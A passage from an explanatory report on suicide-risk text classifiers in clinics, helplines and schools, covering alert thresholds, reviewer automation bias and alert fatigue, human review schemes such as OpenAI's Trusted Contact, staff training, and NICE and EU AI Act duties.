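|---|---|---|---|
| Safety planning and follow-up calls | $96 | 17% | 0.8% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | $1,088 | 53% | 1.7% |

These requirements are very low. Several existing models had PPVs of 2% to 6% for attempts, so a system could be worth its cost even with more than nine in ten of its positive predictions wrong. Ross and colleagues point out that US guidelines recommend anticoagulants for some heart patients whose annual risk of stroke is 0.6% to 2%.

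The required PPV depends on how well the help works, and would double to 1.6% if the calls prevented half as many attempts. Most of the evidence for these treatments comes from people who sought emergency care, often after an attempt, and they may work less well for patients picked out by a computer. The model also leaves out possible harms such as stigma. Its result supports offering voluntary help on weak evidence of risk, but not sending police or forcing an examination. It also doesn't set a PPV for detecting suicidal thoughts in text.

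### Can these costs share a scale?

Many people will object that no number of wasted minutes is as bad as a death. The harms also fall on different people, since the specialist loses time, the student loses privacy, and the missed patient may die. A single ratio doesn't show these differences, and it can also hide unfairness if false alarms fall mostly on one group of students.

The usual reply is that every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed crisis and the harm of a false alarm. For a calibrated classifier, that ratio is (1 − threshold) / threshold. The invented clinic's threshold of 0.20 implies that a missed crisis is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 0.40 would imply that it is only 1.5 times as bad. A manager who refuses to compare the two errors but accepts the vendor's default setting has still adopted a ratio, probably without knowing what it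 is.

This reply is right about thresholds, but it doesn't show that every decision should follow from one. A service can set some limits in advance, such as never calling the police because of a flag alone when a trained person can speak to the writer first. It can then use the cost rule for the remaining choices, and ask patients or students as well as staff what the ratio should be.

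## How staff respond to alerts, and to silence

If a trained person must review each flag before anyone acts on it, that safeguard is only as good as the person's judgment. Like the software, the reviewer has a sensitivity and a specificity, and the software's output can change both.

### The reviewer as a second detector

Suppose a service screens 10,000 messages, 50 of which are true cases. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, so it flags 40 true cases and 199 harmless messages. Reviewers read all 239 flagged messages, confirm 90% of the true cases and dismiss 90% of the false alarms. They escalate 36 true cases and about 20 false alarms.

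PPV rises from 17% to 64%, but sensitivity falls from 80% to 72% because the reviewers dismissed four at-risk people the classifier had flagged. Reviewers who see only flagged cases cannot find the ten the classifier missed, so even perfect reviewers could not raise sensitivity above 80%.

The table adds two other invented teams. One follows the software too readily, and the other has grown tired of it.

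| Reviewers | True flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 199 | 17% | 80% |
| Careful (confirm 90% of true flags, dismiss 90% of false ones) | 36 | 20 | 64% | 72% |
| Too trusting (confirm 95%, dismiss 50%) | 38 | 100 | 28% | 76% |
| Tired (confirm 60%, dismiss 95%) | 24 | 10 | 71% | 48% |

The tired reviewers have the highest PPV. A manager who checked only the confirmed alerts would rate them above the careful team, even though the tired reviewers dismissed 16 of the 40 real cases. Someone has to reread a sample of the dismissed flags to notice this.

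Real reviewers may do worse than 90%. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk*, from MGH Psychiatry News, reports that clinicians' ratings of patients' suicide risk had an AUC of 0.77 for attempts in the next 90 days among outpatients, but only 0.64 among inpatients and 0.60 in emergency departments. However, predicting attempts is a different task from recognising suicidal thoughts in a message.

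Clinicians disagree even when they read the same text. In *Clinical decision making regarding suicide risk*, 262 clinicians read an ambiguous description of a man called Bill, and their ratings of his suicide risk varied greatly. Younger clinicians rated the risk higher when the text gave Bill's age as 79, and older clinicians rated it higher when the text gave his age as 39.

### Following a wrong flag

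Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to relax when it raises no alert, despite other available evidence. The most useful test for a helpline would compare how crisis counsellors judge suicidal messages with and without a wrong flag, but nobody seems to have published one.

The nearest experiment is by Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They gave 438 hospital clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were supposed to choose the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. They also trained one language model to suggest the police more often for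 African-American and Muslim men.

Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed this bias. When the biased model recommended police help outright, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Non-experts showed similar effects. When the same model only flagged a call for "risk of violence", neither group showed the bias.

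Adam and colleagues conclude that a descriptive flag leaves people room to use their own judgement. It may also let them ignore good advice. Descriptive wording weakened the unbiased model's influence too, and non-experts' decisions showed no clear sign that they had used its flags. The experiment concerned violence, so it is only a close parallel to suicide risk alerts.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five experts had scored the options from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.299 with a wrong recommendation, but were about equally confident in both cases. Correct recommendations raised the average only to 0.384, an increase that could have been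 due to chance. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 by itself, so clinicians gained almost nothing from advice that was much better than their own choices.

Some effects in radiology are far larger. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest.

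These were simulations, but something similar happens with real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly reported an irregular rhythm. In 10% of cases this led to unnecessary treatment.

Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in 2025, that compared error-free chatbot advice with advice containing deliberate errors. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% when the advice was wrong in half the cases, according to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter. The newsletter attributes the drop to "AI exposure", but both groups used the chatbot, so the difference reflects the errors in the advice rather than chatbot use itself.

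People can also trust software too little. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists rated summaries of a patient's notes less favourably when told AI had written them, whether or not the summaries were correct. Staff who discount every flag in this way will behave like the tired reviewers in the table, even if they are new to the job.

### Trusting silence

Staff learn from daily experience to trust the absence of an alert, because 99.9% of the invented service's unflagged messages are harmless. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls the resulting mistakes omission errors, in which a psychologist fails to act because the software gave no prompt.

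The experimental evidence again comes from medical images. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* tested radiologists looking for lung cancer on chest X-rays. Without AI, they missed 2.7% of abnormalities. When the AI wrongly reported that an image was normal, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the study presented the AI results. When the AI wrongly flagged an image as abnormal, false positives rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%.

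It isn't clear whether a wrong flag or a wrong all-clear is more persuasive. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites research suggesting that automation bias is strongest when a machine's output indicates that a case is normal. In the X-ray study, misses increased by a much larger factor than false positives, but false positives rose by at least as many percentage points. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite tendency among 420 primary care physicians, who were more likely to change their minds when the AI's recommendation differed from theirs, especially when it recommended treatment.

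A text classifier that raises no flag usually displays nothing, which may reassure staff less than the word "normal" on a screen. But the radiologists had to look at every X-ray, while school staff may never open unflagged writing.

Suppose staff at the invented service also read every conversation, and without the software would notice six of the ten cases it misses. If they relax when the software raises no flag and notice only two, four people who would have received help go without it. The careful reviewers also missed four people, by dismissing true flags.

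Staff may still do better with software than without it. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers accepted the AI's error on 70% of the abnormalities it missed, yet its help raised their AUC from 0.69 to 0.90. A service can become more accurate overall and still miss some cases that its staff would have caught unaided.

### Pop-ups, icons and tired staff

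Alert fatigue means paying less attention to alerts after seeing many that needed no action. At the invented service, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 83% of the time, so careless reading would rarely have visible consequences.

There are fewer experiments on alert fatigue than on automation bias. In the most relevant trial for suicide alerts, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested a related question, whether an alert has to interrupt clinicians to get a response. The trial, reported in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, ran from August 2022 to February 2023 in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The clinics did not screen every patient for suicide risk.

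The trial's model calculated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days from diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic data. It did not analyse anything that patients wrote. In 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), the predicted risk was at least 2%, and the record system randomly showed the clinician either an icon in the patient's record or the same icon with a pop-up window.

| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only |
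|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Clinicians were about 11 times as likely to choose an assessment when the pop-up appeared. (The "18-fold" increase that Walsh and colleagues report is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference between two percentages when one of them is large.)

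The main outcome was a choice clinicians made on a screen, which does not prove that they assessed the patient. In the pop-up group, clinicians who chose to do an assessment recorded one only 52% of the time. Some of the rest may have asked about suicide without writing it down, and others may never have asked. A year earlier, with no alert, the same clinics had recorded assessments in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. The icon therefore seems not to have increased assessments, although the comparison with the earlier year was not randomised.

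The trial could not show whether either alert prevented suicidal behaviour. It was too small to detect a difference in attempts or deaths, and the hospital recorded no suicidal thoughts, attempts or psychiatric admissions in either group within 30 days. Yet the average predicted risk was about 3.4%, which implies roughly 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk for neurology patients, or patients made attempts that the hospital never recorded. If the model overestimated the risk, most of the pop-ups interrupted visits for very little reason.

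The trial also does not show how staff respond after months of frequent alerts. Its 71 clinicians each received about four pop-ups on average in six months, while a moderator or school principal may get that many in a day.

Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019), in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, suggest that passive alerts may cause less fatigue, but staff may also overlook them, as the Vanderbilt icon shows. Hospital staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted an alert to interrupt them only as much as its urgency justified. They also judged an alert by whether it changed patients' care. Administrators instead counted an alert as a success if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, so an alert that everyone dismissed could still meet their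 standard.

### Human review at OpenAI and in schools

Some companies have their own staff review what the classifier flags before sending an alert. OpenAI does this for Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature launched on 7 May 2026. When the software detects talk of self-harm that may indicate a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the friend or relative they have named, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.

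A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers agree the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short notice by email, by text message or in the app. The notice gives the general reason and encourages the contact to check in with the user, but includes no transcript. Since ChatGPT tells the user before the review, even a flag the reviewers dismiss can affect how openly the user writes afterwards.

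OpenAI acknowledges that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". The contact cannot check the notice against the conversation, but may know things the reviewers do not, such as that the user is writing a novel or has just lost a job. Asking the user how they are is a reasonable response to a notice this vague. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the scheme is not an emergency service or a crisis response system.

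OpenAI's announcement does not give the share of true flags that its trained human reviewers confirm, the share of false flags they dismiss, or how often two reviewers agree. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how accurate the review is or which row of the table the team resembles. It is also hard to explain why Common Sense Media's testers received so few parental alerts.

Human review is less common in school monitoring. Only 6 of the 14 companies whose websites O'Daffer and Bloss reviewed reported having a human review team, although 10 reported using AI to flag students' activity. A school that buys a product with human review still needs to ask what the reviewers dismiss, because it won't see those flags. For example, Gaggle's moderators let through many alerts about homework in Lawrence, but nobody outside the company knows how many real cases they dismissed.

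### Workload, nights and liability

Reviewing the invented service's 239 flags at three minutes each takes about 12 hours. A team with only six hours must either halve the time it spends on each flag or leave half of them waiting. Lowering the classifier's threshold to catch more cases would add flags, and the reviewers might then miss more of the true ones.

Working conditions also affect how closely people check a machine. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch its errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several things at once, and at the end of a shift. *The humanitarian AI paradox* adds time pressure, uncertainty and a lack of specialist training. Nearly all of these conditions apply to a principal who opens an alert at home at ten at night, with no colleague to consult and no way to see the student until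 morning. None of the experiments above tested people in that position, so their results may understate the problem.

Fear of liability could push staff towards acting on almost any alert. An alert leaves a record that somebody received a warning, and a reviewer who dismisses it may expect to be blamed if the person is later hurt. A needless phone call to a family seldom carries the same personal risk for the reviewer.

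Under the cost rule, a service that treats a missed case as 20 times as bad as a false alarm sets its threshold at 4.8%. A frightened reviewer may act as though the ratio were 200 to 1 and escalate anything above 0.5%, so that the official threshold has little effect on which cases are escalated.

The Vanderbilt team met the hospital's lawyers before the trial to avoid creating unintended liability for clinicians. The trial did not vary the legal risk, so it can't show how much that risk changes decisions. A service can at least decide in advance who is responsible for a dismissed flag, and state in writing that a documented, reasonable dismissal is acceptable.

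### Scores, highlighted words and explanations

A score shown with an alert can influence a reviewer before they read the message. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, a paper on software that estimates whether AI wrote an essay, argues that a figure such as 87% looks precise and can anchor a teacher's judgement even if the teacher knows the software makes mistakes. Suicide alerts that show a score carry the same danger, especially if the score is uncalibrated. A service could hide the score until the reviewer has read the message and recorded a judgement.

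Software that sorts the queue still influences staff even when its score is hidden. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026), a study of suicide-risk detection in public posts, points out that deciding whom staff look at first is itself consequential triage. *Beyond the Flag* proposes replacing a simple flag with graded severity levels, partly to reduce fatigue and excessive responses, but this benefit is untested. It would also depend on telling severity levels apart, which the German crisis-line classifier did much less reliably than detecting whether there was any risk.

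In *Machine Learning Algorithms in Suicide Prevention* (2020), a survey of mental health clinicians about software flags based on medical records, most respondents preferred to see which features had led to a flag, though only 68 of the 139 participants gave complete answers. Brown and colleagues, who ran the survey, warn that these features may have no causal relation to suicide risk and may be poor targets for treatment, according to Healio's *Features of suicide risk flags detected via machine learning* (2020). For instance, if missed appointments raised a patient's score, getting the patient to attend would not necessarily make them safer.

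An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the antidepressant experiment, Jacobs and colleagues paired some recommendations with four details from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to them. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians averaged 0.262 with these details, 0.298 with no explanation, and 0.327 with an explanation based on prescribing rules. These differences could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that the patient details did harm. But none of the explanations clearly helped clinicians reject bad advice, which is the main reason for providing them.

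People's impressions are a poor guide to whether AI assistance works. In *A Multi-Stage Large Language Model Framework for Extracting Suicide-Related Social Determinants* (2025), six experts looked for factors such as alcohol problems in 28 suicide-related reports, first alone and then, at least a day later, with AI assistance. They preferred working with the AI, felt more confident and took about a minute less per report, but their accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 83.3%. Practice may explain some or all of the gain, since they were annotating the same factors a second time.

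Highlighted words are more useful if staff treat them as a way to check the software. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* recommends them so that a reviewer can compare the software's output with the post instead of deferring to the software, but cautions that they do not by themselves explain a person's risk. In the sleepless patient's message, the software would highlight "keep doing this", the phrase that raised the score most. The specialist could then see that the phrase might refer to suicide or to another bad night. She would still have to open the chat and read the earlier message, where nothing was highlighted, to find out about the six-week-old baby.

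## Training staff on the limits: content, methods and duties

The specialist who opened the sleepless patient's chat needed to know that the software had scored only one message. She didn't need statistics to find out about the six-week-old baby. Much of what staff have to learn is facts like this about the product they use.

### Six questions to answer before acting

A service can answer six questions on one page and show that page beside every alert. The answers below are for an invented school.

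| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What text does the system process? | School email and shared documents, but not private phones or paper. |
| What counts as a case? | The writer's own suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Worry about a friend doesn't count. |
| What share of our flags are true? | 12 of last term's 40. |
| Which cases does it tend to miss? | Indirect wording and messages in Spanish. Reviewers found both in a sample of unflagged text. |
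| How old is the flagged text? | The alert arrived on Monday at 8:05. The student typed the sentence on Friday at 22:40. |
| What can this flag justify? | A private conversation with the counsellor, but not a call to the police. |

The first four answers come from the vendor and the school's own audits, and they remain valid until the software or the students change. Staff have to work out the last two for each alert. If nobody has measured the local PPV, the page should show "unknown" instead of the vendor's figure.

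### What NICE advises about risk scores

Official guidance for clinicians in England limits what a risk score can justify. The guideline, *Self-harm* (2022) from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), covers assessment, management and preventing recurrence. According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, staff should not use risk assessment tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or goes home. Teismann and colleagues quote a further warning against sorting people into low, medium and high risk for those purposes. The guideline is not mandatory, but NICE expects professionals to take it fully into account alongside each patient's needs and preferences.

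In later guidance, NHS England calls fixed risk categories "unacceptable", according to NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide*, partly because staff had judged 80% of the mental health patients who died by suicide to be at low risk when they last saw them. The categories could still contain some information. If staff had classed 95% of all patients as low risk, those patients would have died by suicide at less than a quarter of the rate of the others. But a service that helped only the high-risk group would have left out four of every five patients who died by suicide.

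Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, criticise the guideline, arguing that NICE's review included very little evidence and drew conclusions that were too definite. The later meta-analysis by Spittal and colleagues partly answers this objection by finding poor accuracy across 53 studies of machine-learning models, but it doesn't settle whether a score can help as one consideration among several. Mughal, Ougrin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment and management of self-harm and suicide risk in young people*, tell doctors not to rely "solely" on scores, tools or risk categories when choosing treatment, which is a milder rule than NICE's.

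How the NICE rule applies to a text classifier depends on what staff do with its flags. A clinic that uses flags to decide which message a specialist reads first, and still answers every message, is not using them to predict suicide or refuse care. But cancelling a patient's appointment because her messages scored low is what NICE advises against, even if the vendor calls the product "detection".

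### From the alert to a conversation

If a message describes an attempt in progress, or the writer is about to act and nobody can reach them, staff should call emergency services at once and do the rest afterwards. Otherwise, they can take these steps:

1. Read the flagged text in context, including earlier messages and the title of any assignment. The line that triggered the flag may be a quotation, or a worse one may follow it.
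2. Check when the text was written and by whom. The account holder may have left a laptop open, or may be quoting someone else's email.
3. Contact the person by the least intrusive means that is safe.
4. Ask directly about suicide, for example, "Are you having thoughts of ending your life?"
5. Find out what led to the crisis and what the person needs now.
6. Record what was known, what was decided and why.
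7. Escalate because of what the person says and how they are, not because of the score.

Staff need to take care with old messages at the second step. NB Medical reports that NHS England's guidance cites evidence that people may have no planned intent minutes before they act on a suicidal thought. A message from Friday is therefore a poor guide to how a student feels on Monday, and neither its age nor a calm message on Sunday is a reason to close the alert.

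For the third step, Mughal and colleagues advise speaking to young people with respect, compassion and sympathy. At school, this could mean a quiet word from a counsellor the student knows, rather than a summons to the principal's office. The least intrusive means is not always safe, since an email may go unread all night, and a call home could put a student in danger if she has written about violence there. Staff should also be honest about how they found out. EdSurge reports that Brittani Phillips, the Florida counsellor who called a boy's mother after an evening alert, tells her students that their chats are confidential until they can't be.

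Some staff hesitate to ask about suicide, but Teismann and colleagues note that many suicidal patients want someone to talk with them in detail about their thoughts. Patient Safety Learning's *Self-harm* (2022) reports that NICE encourages GPs to ask about thoughts of self-harm or suicide during consultations and medicine reviews.

For the fifth step, Teismann and colleagues recommend inviting the person to tell the story of the moment when they felt closest to suicide, which usually takes about ten minutes. Staff then explore how intense and persistent the thoughts are, what drives them, and what would help the person feel safer. The conversation can lead to a safety plan that the person and the clinician write together, with emergency contacts and ways to limit access to lethal means. In Gold Coast, Australia, mental health services replaced risk categories with an approach based on needs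 and severity, and 35% fewer people returned after another suicide attempt. This is an association, and other changes at the service may have contributed. A principal without clinical training can ask the first question and listen, but should then bring in someone who can make the plan.

Notes matter because, as Teismann and colleagues explain, the law requires clinicians to assess carefully and act reasonably on what they could have known at the time, though it doesn't typically require them to predict suicide. "Alert reviewed, no concerns" doesn't show a careful assessment or a reasonable response. A useful note might read, "Line is from a play she is rehearsing. Spoke to her at 9:20, asked about suicide, she said no. Seeing her again Thursday."

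The hardest decision is when to override someone's wishes. Teismann and colleagues would reserve coercion for patients who lack the capacity to decide about their own safety, however high their risk appears. They concede that capacity is hard to judge when hopelessness has narrowed a person's thinking. The rule is also a poor fit for schools, because a 13-year-old can't take sole responsibility for such a decision, and staff may have a legal duty to involve a parent. Under the rule, a software risk score cannot justify forcing care on someone, because it doesn't measure whether they can understand and weigh their options.

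### When there is no flag

Staff should never treat the absence of a flag as evidence that someone is safe. It can lower the odds of risk if the person writes openly and the classifier rarely misses such text, but a counsellor can seldom check either condition for a particular student. Teismann and colleagues cite research in which about 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour did not disclose them to others.

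A counsellor who is worried about a student should speak to him without checking the alert log first. She should not record "no alerts this term" in his file as a finding, because the next reader may take it as evidence that he is safe. If he had an alert in October, the absence of alerts in November doesn't show that he has recovered. He may have learned which account the school monitors. When parents sign up for notifications, they also need to hear that a lack of alerts doesn't show that their child is safe.

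Teismann and colleagues warn that screening questionnaires and checklists in schools can create a false sense of security. They suggest that schools consider prevention for all students, with regular chances to talk about suicidal thoughts and information about coping and support. Monitoring software can create the same false sense of security, and it does so without anyone asking the student anything. If a school offers every student a conversation, staff don't have to guess which unflagged students need one.

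### An exercise: 40 alerts in a term

Suppose a school with 800 students receives 40 alerts in a term. Its last audit found a local PPV of 30%, counting an alert as true if the text expressed the writer's own suicidal thoughts or self-injury. How many true alerts should the counsellor expect, and what can she not know about the students who were not flagged?

She should expect about 12 true alerts and 28 false ones. By chance alone, the number of true alerts would fall between 7 and 18 in about 19 terms out of 20, so a term with only nine does not mean the software has got worse. The 30% is also uncertain. If it comes from 12 true alerts among last term's 40, the real PPV could be from about 17% to 47%.

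Twelve true alerts may come from fewer than 12 students. By February of one school year, Phillips had received 19 "severe" alerts from her school's app, which had 393 active users. EdSurge reports that some students had caused several of these alerts, but that the company does not separate incidents by student. Some of the alerts were not genuine. Phillips says that middle school students, usually boys, occasionally type false disclosures of abuse to see whether she will follow up. Staff can't safely identify a test from the text alone, so she still has to check whether each disclosure is genuine.

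The counsellor will also get runs of false alarms. The chance that any five alerts in a row are all false is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and in a term with 40 alerts she will probably have at least one such run. After such a run, the next alert is still as likely to be true as any other. A trainee who has worked this out beforehand may be less inclined to skim the sixth alert.

Under the invented figures used earlier to match thresholds to responses, a private conversation needs a PPV of at least 9%, telling a parent needs 25%, and sending police needs 80%. A flag with a 30% PPV therefore easily justifies a conversation but doesn't justify sending police. Telling a parent before anyone has read the text or spoken to the student is doubtful, because the real PPV may be below 25%. The 30% applies only until a staff member opens the alert. The probability that the flag is correct falls to almost nothing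 if the text is a history essay, and rises far above 30% if it describes a plan for that evening.

Staff can learn almost nothing from the 40 alerts about how many suicidal students the software did not flag. In the table below, each true alert comes from a different student, and half of the suicidal students write nothing on a school account about being suicidal.

| Sensitivity of the software | Suicidal students who wrote about it | Of these, missed | Suicidal students who wrote nothing | All suicidal students not flagged |
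|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| 30% | 40 | 28 | 40 | 68 |

Every row produces the same 12 true alerts, so the counsellor cannot tell from her log which row describes her school. She also cannot tell which students the system missed. A review of unflagged text could narrow down the third column but not the fourth. A trainee who answers that the other 760 students are fine has misunderstood the exercise, because the log cannot show that.

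The exercise can end with a student the software has never flagged. A teacher mentions that the boy has stopped handing in work and has told a classmate that everyone would be better off without him. The counsellor should see him that day, as she would if the school had no software.

### What each role needs

Triage reviewers decide within minutes and rarely meet the person who wrote the message. They need a written definition of a case and practice on borderline messages. They also need to know that any flag they dismiss may be a missed case. When they are unsure, the rules should let them pass the message on without having to justify the decision. Their error rates matter as much as the software's, so they should expect colleagues to reread some of the flags they dismiss.

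Helpline counsellors need the flag less because they talk to everyone anyway. The main risk is that they treat a texter's place in the queue as an assessment. A texter who waited 40 minutes without a flag needs the same direct question about suicide as one the software moved to the front.

School staff often have the least clinical training and the fewest colleagues to ask. A principal who may get an alert at home needs to know beforehand whom to phone at ten at night and which decisions not to make alone. Role play is a sensible way to practise the first two minutes of the conversation with a student, since a student who feels accused may say nothing. Teachers who never see an alert still need to know that the absence of one doesn't mean a student is safe, because they are the most likely to notice an at-risk student the system hasn't flagged.

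Clinicians already know how to assess a patient, but they may read a score as a clinical risk category. Spittal and colleagues calculated the PPV of a hypothetical algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10 in different groups. It would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population over a year, and 66% for repeated self-harm among patients discharged after treatment for self-harm. A clinician can't interpret a score without knowing which outcome it predicts and in which population. Most risk scales used after self-harm did no better than the ratings of clinicians or of the patients themselves, and some did considerably worse, according to the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict*.

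Clinicians also have to distinguish asking about present suicidal thoughts from predicting future acts, because the guidance on each differs. Spittal and colleagues note that in the United States, the Joint Commission recommends screening all patients over 12 in behavioural health services for suicidal thoughts, while the Preventive Services Task Force does not recommend screening for suicide risk in primary care.

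Managers who buy or tune the system need the most training in statistics because they choose the threshold, decide which response a flag sets off, and plan how many staff will read alerts at night. They also negotiate the contract, which should require the vendor to announce updates and give the service access to unflagged text for audits. They should take the course before anyone else, because front-line staff won't be able to fill in the page of six answers if their managers can't.

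### Which teaching methods have support

The experiments on automation bias described earlier measured how wrong advice affects people's judgement, and they show which problems training has to address. None compared trained crisis staff with untrained ones, so they provide no effect size for any of the methods below and no estimate of how long a benefit would last.

General AI training is not enough to solve these problems. The doctors in the Pakistani trial of chatbot advice had already received AI training, as the trial's title indicates, but their diagnoses were less accurate when the advice contained errors. Since both groups had training, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

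**Teaching in counts of people** addresses a mistake that professionals also make, which is to treat PPV as a measure of how often a tool is right overall. *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) asks universities and professional bodies to tell their students and members to follow the NICE guideline. It says that suicide risk tools have a PPV below 5%, "which means they are wrong over 95% of the time". That error rate applies only to the tools' positive predictions.

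Counts make the difference easier to see. Suppose 70 of 10,000 patients die by suicide within a year. A model with the 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity that Spittal and colleagues found for suicide would flag about 32 of the 70 and about 497 of the other 9,930. It would classify 95% of all patients correctly, but 94% of its flags would be false. It would also miss 38 of the 70 who died, which neither percentage shows. A trainee can check all of this by adding and subtracting the counts, without Bayes' rule.

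**Practice with deliberately wrong outputs** should include both false flags and missed cases. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms had first seen ten correct ones, and a vendor's demonstration can build trust in the same way. Missed cases are too rare for a practice set to use realistic proportions. At the invented service where 99.9% of unflagged messages were harmless, a trainee would have to read about 1,000 of them to find one missed case. The trainer therefore has to add more missed cases and tell trainees how rare they are in real work, or trainees may overestimate how often they occur.

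**Judging before seeing the flag** means recording an opinion of the text, then comparing it with the software's output. A written record is useful because people may not notice the software's influence. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians felt about equally confident with and without wrong advice. In triage, reviewers who receive only flagged messages already know that each one has a flag, so a service has to mix in some unflagged messages, as it would for a local audit.

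**Feedback from local audits** has to include the true cases that reviewers dismissed. Staff often learn about false alarms in everyday work, for example when a counsellor speaks to a student and finds that the text was a song lyric, but they rarely learn that a reviewer wrongly closed a flag. Without an audit, they can therefore learn to dismiss more and more flags. Numbers for one person will usually be small, so a reviewer who wrongly dismissed two of eight true cases will benefit more from rereading those two messages with a colleague than from a score of 75%.

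A large service could test whether its training works by training a randomly chosen half of its reviewers in January and the rest in May. All reviewers would judge a fresh set of labelled messages before the January course, just after it and three months later. Because the second group would not yet have been trained, its scores would show how much reviewers improve through practice alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reviewers' sensitivity from 72% to 85%, each group would need to make about 150 judgements on true cases, or 15 each for ten reviewers. Each group would need more if some reviewers are consistently better than others. A school has too few staff for this, but several districts could run the test together.

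### Legal duties in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act already requires some training. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's main training provisions with effect from 27 July 2026.

| Duty | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | All AI systems | 2 February 2025, with new wording from 27 July 2026 |
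| Design for human oversight (Article 14) and assign trained overseers (Article 26) | High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same | High-risk systems in products regulated under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Lawmakers weakened the duty because they judged it a burden, particularly for smaller companies. The measures must still take account of the staff's knowledge, the setting, and the people on whom the organisation uses the system. At a crisis service, those people may be suicidal, so a general course on writing chatbot prompts would be a poor fit.

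The duty covers "deployers", which include any organisation using an AI system under its own authority, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A clinic in Lyon or a helpline in Berlin therefore has this duty now if it uses a trained classifier. A service outside the EU also has it if people use the system's output in the EU. A parent who uses a monitoring app at home does not have this duty. A plain keyword list may fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs.

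Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that organisations need no certificate, standard course or AI officer. It recommends starting with the basics, then covering the organisation's own systems and their risks, and ending with training for each role. It also advises keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone comes to harm.

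The provisions on human oversight, which do not apply yet, are closer to what crisis staff need. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

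If a system is already in use when the duties begin, they will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. However, under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

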